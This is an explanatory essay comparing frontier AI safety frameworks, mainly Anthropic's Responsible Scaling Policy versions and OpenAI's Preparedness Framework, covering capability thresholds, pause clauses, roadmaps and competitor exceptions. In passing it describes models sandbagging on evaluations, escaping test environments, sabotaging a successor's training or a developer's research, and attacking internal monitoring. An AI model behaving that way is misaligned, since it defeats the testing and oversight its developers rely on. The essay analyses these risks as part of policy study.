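# What frontier AI safety frameworks commit their developers to: pause pledges, capability thresholds and non-binding roadmaps

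## Safety frameworks and the three kinds of promise in them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will look for severe dangers in its frontier models, and what it will do when it finds them. Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose AI systems of their day. The dangers could kill large numbers of people or destabilise whole countries. For example, a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, or break into well-defended computer networks on its own. Companies write these frameworks themselves and can revise them. Much of the text is procedure (which tests to run, how often, who reads the results), but it also contains promises, some of which would be expensive to keep.

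### How the frameworks came about

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) credits METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, with introducing the approach. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that framework covers areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and AI self-improvement, and commits OpenAI to delay a release or add safeguards where it judges the risk unacceptable. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the text dated from 2023 and that the company's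 models had begun to approach or cross the framework's thresholds.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared these first three frameworks and found that each set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's protective measures fell short.

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government, which announced the commitments with South Korea's, listed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies agreed to name thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced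 it. They would continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged the remaining risk to be below those thresholds. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Taken alone, that sentence allows no exceptions, but the rest of the text loosens the commitment. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses its own models. The preamble describes the commitments as voluntary and lets signatories change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

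### Why developers wrote them

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that announced the third version of Anthropic's policy, describes the company's original motives. In 2023, when language models did little more than chat, Anthropic wanted rules for risks that did not exist yet. It adopted if-then commitments, in which the company promises to introduce a specified set of stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a specified level of ability. A company can then agree on how to handle dangerous models without first settling how soon, or whether, they will arrive.

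Anthropic also hoped its policy would have three side effects. Staff would build a safeguard faster if they could not launch a model without it, rivals might copy the policy, and a crossed threshold might give governments a clear moment to act. By Anthropic's own account, the first two largely happened and the third did not. One reason was that tests of its models often could neither rule out a danger nor establish it.

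There is decent evidence that other companies copied Anthropic's framework. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies with similar frameworks and think many used Anthropic's as a model. The promise made in Seoul to publish a framework presumably also explains some of the eleven.

### Tripwires, pause clauses and roadmaps

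A capability threshold describes a dangerous level of ability. It becomes a commitment, or tripwire, only when the developer also states what it must do once a model reaches that level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Beside it, Anthropic wrote, "The ASL-3 Security Standard is required." This standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) is a package of protections meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

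OpenAI has a tripwire at what it calls the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or attack such systems, with little or no human guidance. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached that level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it and therefore needed stronger safeguards, but did not conclude that it must withhold the model. A tripwire requires the developer to put certain measures in place, after which work can continue.

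A pause clause commits a developer to stop training, internal use or release if a model becomes dangerous before the required safeguards are ready. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had such a clause for training: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". A company can also pause without a clause requiring it. Anthropic appears to have done so when it put off training its next model from November 2026 to January, a step that Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes as proactive.

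A framework can set a capability threshold without a general commitment to pause when it is met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. This threshold concerns AI assistance doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, that finding calls for a list of security, monitoring and testing measures, but it obliges the company to delay its work only in certain competitive situations.

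A roadmap is a published list of dated safety goals that the developer reports on but does not promise to meet. Anthropic has kept one since February 2026. The company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. One goal on its roadmap was to have an internal method by 1 January 2027 that did at least as well as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic wrote that it had "moderate confidence" it could achieve this. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marked the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, based on the company's own assessment. If Anthropic had missed the date, its policy would have required it only to report the miss.

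### The six parts of a commitment

Each of these promises can be analyzed in terms of six parts: a trigger, the action it requires, who decides, who checks, how the promise can be changed, and the penalty for breaking it. Weakness in one part can undermine the others. The training pause in Version 2.2 is a useful example because Anthropic specified more of these parts than most such clauses would need to sound firm.

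Its trigger had three conditions: one of Anthropic's models already needed ASL-3 security, that security was not in place, and a newer model still in pretraining (the long first stage of training) had at least matched the older one. Anthropic defined this last condition as 1x or more in "Effective Compute", a measure that converts test performance into computing power. If a model performs as well as a baseline model would have with K times the training compute, the increase in Effective Compute is K, so 1x means parity. Anthropic conceded that how to track this was an open research question. If it could not show that a model was well short of the threshold for stronger security, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

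The required action was narrower than the word "pause" suggests. Anthropic would stop training the newer model until it had the security standard in place and had established that the standard was sufficient for that model. It could then resume training even if it still lacked the matching ASL-3 protections against misuse by customers. Other clauses covered models already on sale.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, had the final word on whether a model was safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards met the standard, so they could both begin and end a pause. Before moving ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic consults on the policy, but they did not have to seek consent from either. It matters who decides, because a company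 that faces added burdens when it crosses a threshold has a reason not to declare it crossed. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic itself cited this perverse incentive as one reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

Version 2.2 relied mostly on insiders to check compliance. Staff could report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, the company would commission an outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could check whether the company had written the report on a model's capabilities, but would not assess whether its conclusions were right.

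Outsiders who do examine the substance can disagree with the company. One example from after the rewrite is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). With access to non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

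The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes to the clause, and the board could approve them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic had to publish the new version before it took effect, but the policy set no minimum notice, and nobody outside the company's structures had to agree.

The penalty was the weakest part. If Anthropic confirmed a breach, it would take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" and document it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer would keep the board informed of substantial cases. Anthropic specified no fine and gave no outsider a claim against it. Embarrassment was still some deterrent. Williams and Freund argue that the pledge made releasing a model without adequate protection more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that breaking it might have prompted regulators to step in.

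### Three senses of "binding"

People who disagree about whether a clause like this one is binding often mean different things by "binding". Some may mean that the wording is mandatory, with "will" or "must" instead of "aim to". Others may mean that the clause is hard for the company to change, because someone independent has to agree or because a change takes a long time. Still others may mean that an outsider, such as a court or a regulator, can force the company to comply or penalize it for failing to.

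The training pause was binding in its wording but, judging by the policy's text, in neither of the other two ways. "We will pause" leaves little room for interpretation. But the board could replace that sentence, and the policy has changed often. The changelog in Anthropic's Version 3.4 lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from February 2026 onwards, though many of the changes were small. Requiring a board vote is a real obstacle to changes if the directors disagree with the chief executive, but it is still a check within the company.

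This helps explain a dispute over the older policy. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding, and that many people seem to have read it that way, although a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. The wording supported readers who relied on the verb, but they were mistaken if they thought Anthropic could not alter the promise.

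The Seoul sentence is worded just as firmly, but it is harder to change than a company's own policy because no signatory can rewrite the shared text alone. A company can still gain much the same freedom by raising its own threshold as it would by deleting the sentence. The signatories also gave no one the power to enforce it. When a reporter asked Britain's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the reply printed in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* began, "The agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves."

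Roadmaps mix mandatory and softer wording. Anthropic says it "will maintain" a roadmap and report on it, but describes the goals in it as "not hard commitments". The company would break its policy if it stopped publishing the roadmap, but it could miss every date and still comply as long as it acknowledged the misses.

A company's own framework cannot provide outside enforcement. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks, and a company's board cannot repeal those laws. But a legal duty to have a framework does not by itself require a pause clause. Where those laws require more than the Responsible Scaling Policy covers, or something different, Anthropic responds in separate compliance documents. It still calls the policy itself "our voluntary framework".

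## Tripwires and pause clauses: what triggers a stop, and what stops

A safety framework can stop work only after someone at the company concludes that a model has the dangerous ability the framework describes. If the description is vague or the evidence is ambiguous, a company can keep a strict pause clause for years without having to use it.

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research twice within five months of introducing it in its present form. METR has measured something close to it, and in November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold.

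### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, two of them about chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of those two if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon, and Anthropic reworded it in May 2026. Under Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19's but demands more ability from the model, which must be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists (Anthropic suggests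 there are hundreds), whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

The threshold for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, depends on both a model's capabilities and how people use it. It covers systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that later leads to catastrophe.

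The last threshold covers automated research and development in fields where very fast progress could upset international security. For now, Anthropic tests only for automation of AI research, partly because it expects models to be strongest there. There are two ways to reach the threshold.

One is substitution, which means that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined by Anthropic as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion would count. A model that could replace only nineteen in twenty of them would not meet this test, even if it changed the company greatly.

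The other is acceleration, which doesn't require AI to be able to replace anyone. Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to be improving at double the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

### How 9x becomes 81x

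Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example in a footnote. In the example, a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses for training and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81. The threshold is therefore around 81x a year.

If the normal gain is 9x a year, doubling the pace means a gain of 81x in a year, not 18x, because the gains multiply from year to year. At the normal rate, an 18x gain takes about 1.3 years (log 18 ÷ log 9), so a company that achieved it in twelve months would be moving only about a third faster than normal. In general, if the normal gain is g a year, the threshold is g².

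Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. On the same figures, if AI assistance doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise 9x in a year instead of 3x. Computing power depends on chips and data centres, so it might still only triple. The total gain would then be 27x, which is one and a half times the normal rate. With computing power still tripling, doubling the rate to 81x would require algorithms to improve 27x in the year, three times as fast as usual.

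### Why Anthropic redefined the threshold

Version 3.0, in February 2026, described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. After readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic meant the rate of progress. On the figures above, the choice between the two readings is the difference between 81x and roughly 27x.

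Version 3.1 also changed the baseline. Anthropic would compare current progress with the rate it would expect if AI were making no significant contribution to research, rather than with a fixed historical period. The new comparison is arguably closer to what the company wants to know, but Anthropic has to estimate the baseline because nobody can observe it.

This baseline led to another problem, which Anthropic addressed in July with Version 3.4. If chips became scarce, progress without AI assistance might slow from 9x a year to 3x, and AI assistance might bring it back up to 9x. Without AI, 9x progress would take two years instead of one, so AI would have doubled the rate of progress. The doubling required by Version 3.1 would have occurred even though progress was no faster than before the shortage.

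Under Version 3.4, the rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If that record was 9x, the imaginary company above would now need 81x. Anthropic reasoned that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well stay level instead of accelerating. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up their own development and the resulting better systems speed it up further. Anthropic conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

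A smaller edit also made the threshold harder to reach. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration, while Version 3.4 requires that this seem likely. The argument about slowdowns is reasonable, and Anthropic declared about four months later that it had reached the stricter threshold, which makes it less likely that the company raised the threshold to stay below it.

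### Anthropic's determinations and METR's estimate

Anthropic was already struggling under its older policy to judge whether a model had reached a capability threshold. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

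If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to produce an "affirmative case", an analysis of the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and of how the company had reduced them. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised for future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That report appears to contain much of the same analysis, so the formal finding mattered less than it might have. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 replaced the policy.

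Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed that argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and reported that the non-public evidence it received included some results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating research.

In the autumn, METR studied the pace of Anthropic's work using internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers believed that help from AI caused much of the increase.

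METR was measuring something narrower than the acceleration threshold, though the two sound almost identical. It measured performance on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and usually a clear way to tell success from failure. Anthropic's threshold refers to capabilities in aggregate, which would include messier work. Models could improve twice as quickly at well-specified tasks without doing so at messier work.

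The baselines also differ, which could cause an error in either direction. METR compared the present with the previous year. Anthropic has to compare it with a world without AI assistance and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such assistance. If AI was already speeding up progress a year ago, twice that year's pace would be more than double the rate without AI. If the previous year was slow by historical standards, twice its pace might be less than double the fastest sustained pace without AI.

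METR's view of what caused the speed-up largely meets Anthropic's test on that point, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly played a substantial role. The remaining question is whether the trend is likely to reinforce itself, and a comparison between two years can hardly settle that. Anthropic declared in November that it had reached its threshold. METR's estimate makes that believable, but the company could have accepted every number in the estimate and still argued that it had not reached the threshold.

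### What the finding requires

The declaration triggered less than it might appear to. Beside each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Its plans for automated research include ambitious security projects, detailed logs of all critical AI development, and a systematic search for misaligned behaviour in its models. According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds none, though its placement makes the plans look like duties that begin at the threshold. Anthropic had already launched the planned security projects by April, months before it declared the threshold reached.

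The industry recommendations are much more demanding. A developer at this level should make a strong argument that its model will not significantly help anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, cause a catastrophe. It should also have controls that even its own chief executive could not get around. Anthropic endorses these recommendations but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

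However, a model past this threshold counts as "highly capable". Anthropic must then obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and leaves out information an expert reader would need. It must also delay development and deployment as needed to contain the risk, but only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors or they all have strong safeguards. Otherwise, Anthropic is free to pause, and it says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

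The older pledge had no such precondition. In its October 2024 changelog entry, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The training pause in Version 2.2 applied that commitment to a particular case. Anthropic now describes the earlier policy as a promise to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did, though the competitor footnote that Williams and Freund point to qualifies that account.

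The pledge survived from 2023 to 2025, but its triggers changed a good deal. Under the first version, Anthropic relied on tests that it specified in advance and its board approved, and it aimed for a sixfold margin between current models and a threshold. A model's ability to survive and replicate without human help would automatically trigger stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic made that ability a checkpoint that would instead prompt more testing and faster preparation. It also dropped the fixed margin because it concluded that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how big the margin should be.

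The 2024 version loosened some commitments, but it also required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that its models were far enough from each threshold, which put the burden of proof on the company. Checking only whether the promise to pause was still there would have missed most of what had changed.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly amplifies an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens up an unprecedented one.

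In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a regulated or new biological agent without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

In cybersecurity, the High level is below the Critical level that Astra reached. A model is rated High if it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

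OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds can be compared directly with Anthropic's. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

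OpenAI's fivefold threshold is a far higher bar than Anthropic's doubling. If progress in 2024 had run at 9x a year, as in Anthropic's example, five times that pace would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000x, in a year, while double the pace would mean 9², or 81x. But OpenAI measures against a past year, so it does not have to guess how the field would have developed without AI.

OpenAI's requirements at High depend on the ability. For biology and cybersecurity, it requires stronger security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before it releases the model externally. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, since a model that can break into systems could attack OpenAI's own monitoring. For self-improvement, the table of thresholds lists only security controls. At Critical, the instruction for all three is to "halt further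 development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

### Crossing a threshold and failing to rule it out

A test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks it. If a model breaks into a hardened system, testers know it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may not have given it the right tools and instructions, or it may be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model might do in the real world.

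As models approach a threshold, a company can expect to spend some time unable to say whether they have crossed it. What happens in that period depends on who has the burden of proof. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy put it on the company, so uncertainty counted in favour of stronger safeguards. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic considers the research threshold reached "if we determine" that one of the tests applies, so uncertainty about that threshold no longer automatically favours stronger safeguards. This change may matter more than either of the year's changes to the threshold's definition.

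OpenAI's framework falls in between. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The group has no general rule requiring it to assume the worst. However, OpenAI says it will begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and it requires extra safeguards during development for any model that it forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI has a lot of room to decide how extensive these measures are.

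OpenAI acted on this weaker kind of finding with Astra in August 2026, when it said it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this step as a requirement of the framework. OpenAI's firm finding that Astra had reached the threshold came 25 days after the first announcement, so waiting for it would have delayed any safeguards that depended on it by nearly a month.

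### What stops

A developer can stop training a model, stop using it internally, or hold back its release. Holding back release interrupts research the least, but it does nothing to prevent harm the model might cause inside the company, for example by escaping from a test environment or sabotaging the training of its successor. The table compares the main clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Clause | Threshold | What stops | Verb | Exceptions | Who decides |
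|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Version 2.2 | A model in pretraining at least matches one that needs ASL-3 security, and that security is not in place | Training of the newer model | "will pause" | Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, Version 3.4 | Automated AI research, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Development and deployment | "will delay", as needed | No duty to delay in other competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk |
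| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | External release, until safeguards are sufficient | "must have" safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without them | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse the decision |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws | External release and large-scale internal deployment, until safeguards are sufficient | "must have" safeguards; "require" for internal use | As above | As above |
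| OpenAI, Critical in any category | A new route to severe harm without precedent | Further development | "halt" | As above | As above |

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have at least made the Seoul promise to stop in the extreme case.

OpenAI's Critical clause covers more work than any other in the table. Read literally, though, it halts that work only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, which is easier than implementing them. Elsewhere, the framework says that models at this level must have sufficient safeguards during development, which would close the gap if OpenAI applies both passages together. The 2025 text contains no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

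It is also somewhat unclear what counts as "development". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published while the status of Astra was still uncertain, OpenAI said that some training and evaluation of the model met its new security requirements, and that a significant number of other workloads would remain paused until they did too. A company can therefore pause particular computing jobs without stopping all work on a model.

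Since then, OpenAI has been moving its checks to earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

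According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal deployment and another to move to external deployment. These reviews do not depend on a capability threshold, because the company must approve each move even if nobody has found the model dangerous. This avoids much of the trouble with definitions, although the strength of the reviews still depends on what the reviewers will accept.

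### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee any safeguards?

Coggins and colleagues (2025) take a harsher view of OpenAI's text in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They use affordance theory, which studies what an object enables people to do or discourages them from doing, to examine which actions the framework's provisions request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow. On their reading, the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks and allows the chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities.

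Under the decision-making section of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group's participation. OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster".

The standard for safeguards is also loose. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI does not say what probability of harm would be low enough, or how sure it would have to be. It gives many examples of safeguards against misuse and misalignment, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but says the list is not definitive. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time, preferred the new structure to the old one but concluded that, without a stated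 level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Still, "does not guarantee any" goes too far if it refers to the framework's wording. OpenAI says that it "will require" a list of security practices for High models, including specific ones such as multi-factor authentication, logged access and incident response staff on call around the clock. Releasing a High model without any safeguards against misuse would also contradict several clear statements in the framework. The power to accept residual risk does not obviously override them, because residual risk is what remains after safeguards. The board may also reverse the leadership's decisions.

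The conclusion of Coggins and colleagues is stronger if a guarantee means that nobody at OpenAI could release a dangerous model while following the written procedure. The chief executive could decide, against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, that modest safeguards were sufficient and release the model. The board could intervene but would not have to. For a High model, the text guarantees some security measures and a process for considering the rest, but it leaves the strength of the protections against misuse to the judgement of the company's leaders.

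## Pausing alone: competitor exceptions and the argument over them

If a company pauses work on a dangerous model while competitors carry on without strong safeguards, it could lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote exceptions for this situation into their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and made its general duty to delay depend on its competitors.

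### What Version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

With Version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It also stopped assigning fixed safeguards to capability levels that its models had yet to reach. Under Version 2.2, any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress needed at least Anthropic's ASL-4 security standard, which would stop state-level attackers from stealing the model's weights. In Version 3.0, similar security is only a recommendation for the whole industry.

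Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. It promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 at its two weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors did. But Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep that promise.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with its roadmap and its Risk Reports, which are public assessments of the overall risk from its models. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. A finding of unacceptable risk was supposed to lead to a stop under the old policy, but now it leads to a public explanation, and to a stop only if Anthropic's competitors meet certain conditions.

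The old policy also had an exception based on competitors' actions. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version, in which Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version set a much lower bar, allowing this if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act.

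The exception was therefore already broad, but Anthropic had to invoke it. Williams and Freund write that before the rewrite Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not keep up, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and must raise them only if others do or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements differ most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the old one kept the strong safeguards in place and the new one does not require Anthropic to adopt them.

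### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Appendix A of Version 3.0 covers three situations in which Anthropic has obligations that depend on where its competitors stand. Only two can require a delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the research threshold. A model's ability to help design a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger either duty.

The scenario in which **Anthropic is in the lead** applies if it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop another. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty also ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, which is a lower standard than the clear evidence needed to start it.

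A delay of this kind also tends to use up the lead that justifies it. If Anthropic were six months ahead and stopped completely, competitors that kept their pace would catch up in about six months. The duty to delay would then lapse, whether or not the safeguards were ready.

**Competitors with strong safety measures.** This scenario applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until, as far as it can tell, its overall risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs. The duty does not arise if even one of these competitors is careless, or too secretive for Anthropic to get that evidence. It presumably ends early if one of them drops its safeguards, since the scenario requires all of them to have strong ones.

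If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard against one of the main risks, and Anthropic could adopt something as good at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to do so. The appendix sets no capability threshold or deadline for this requirement. For example, if a competitor built an inexpensive filter that blocked far more requests for help with weapons, Anthropic would have to try to match it, but would not have to hold back a model in the meantime.

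These scenarios do not cover a competitor that is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, although it gave roughly this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had reached the research threshold, it met the part of the test that concerns its own models. Whether it also had to delay anything depended on what it knew about OpenAI, Google and others.

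Anthropic added the statement that it remains free to pause in other circumstances only in Version 3.1, in April, a revision it described as mostly clarification. The company was already free to pause, so the addition matters mainly as a statement of intent, and Anthropic did not say what would lead it to pause.

### Marginal risk

These exceptions rest on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If five companies sell models that give the same dangerous help to anyone who asks, and one company withdraws its model, attackers will use one of the other four. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero, even though the five together have created the whole danger.

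The reasoning is strongest for misuse, where an attacker can switch from one model to another. It is weaker for misalignment, because the risk that a competitor's model might sabotage the competitor's research doesn't reduce the risk that Anthropic's model sabotages Anthropic's, and the two risks add up. Appendix A's delays apply to models that automate AI research, where sabotage is one of the main worries, so the case for going ahead with those models has to rest more on what Anthropic could achieve by staying at the frontier.

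Anthropic put some conditions on marginal-risk arguments. If it concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report. It must also explain there how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, Anthropic also needs approval from its board and the Trust.

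### Exceptions at OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has an exception closer to Anthropic's old one. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information supporting the claim that they are stronger.

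On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's old exception, under which a competitor only had to be *about* to pass a threshold. It also puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, whose safeguards stay where they are if it cannot find out what a competitor is doing. Under Appendix A, by contrast, a lack of information means that Anthropic has no duty to delay. Still, if the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the requirement to stay ahead of it with weak ones. The main protection left would then be OpenAI's own judgement that overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

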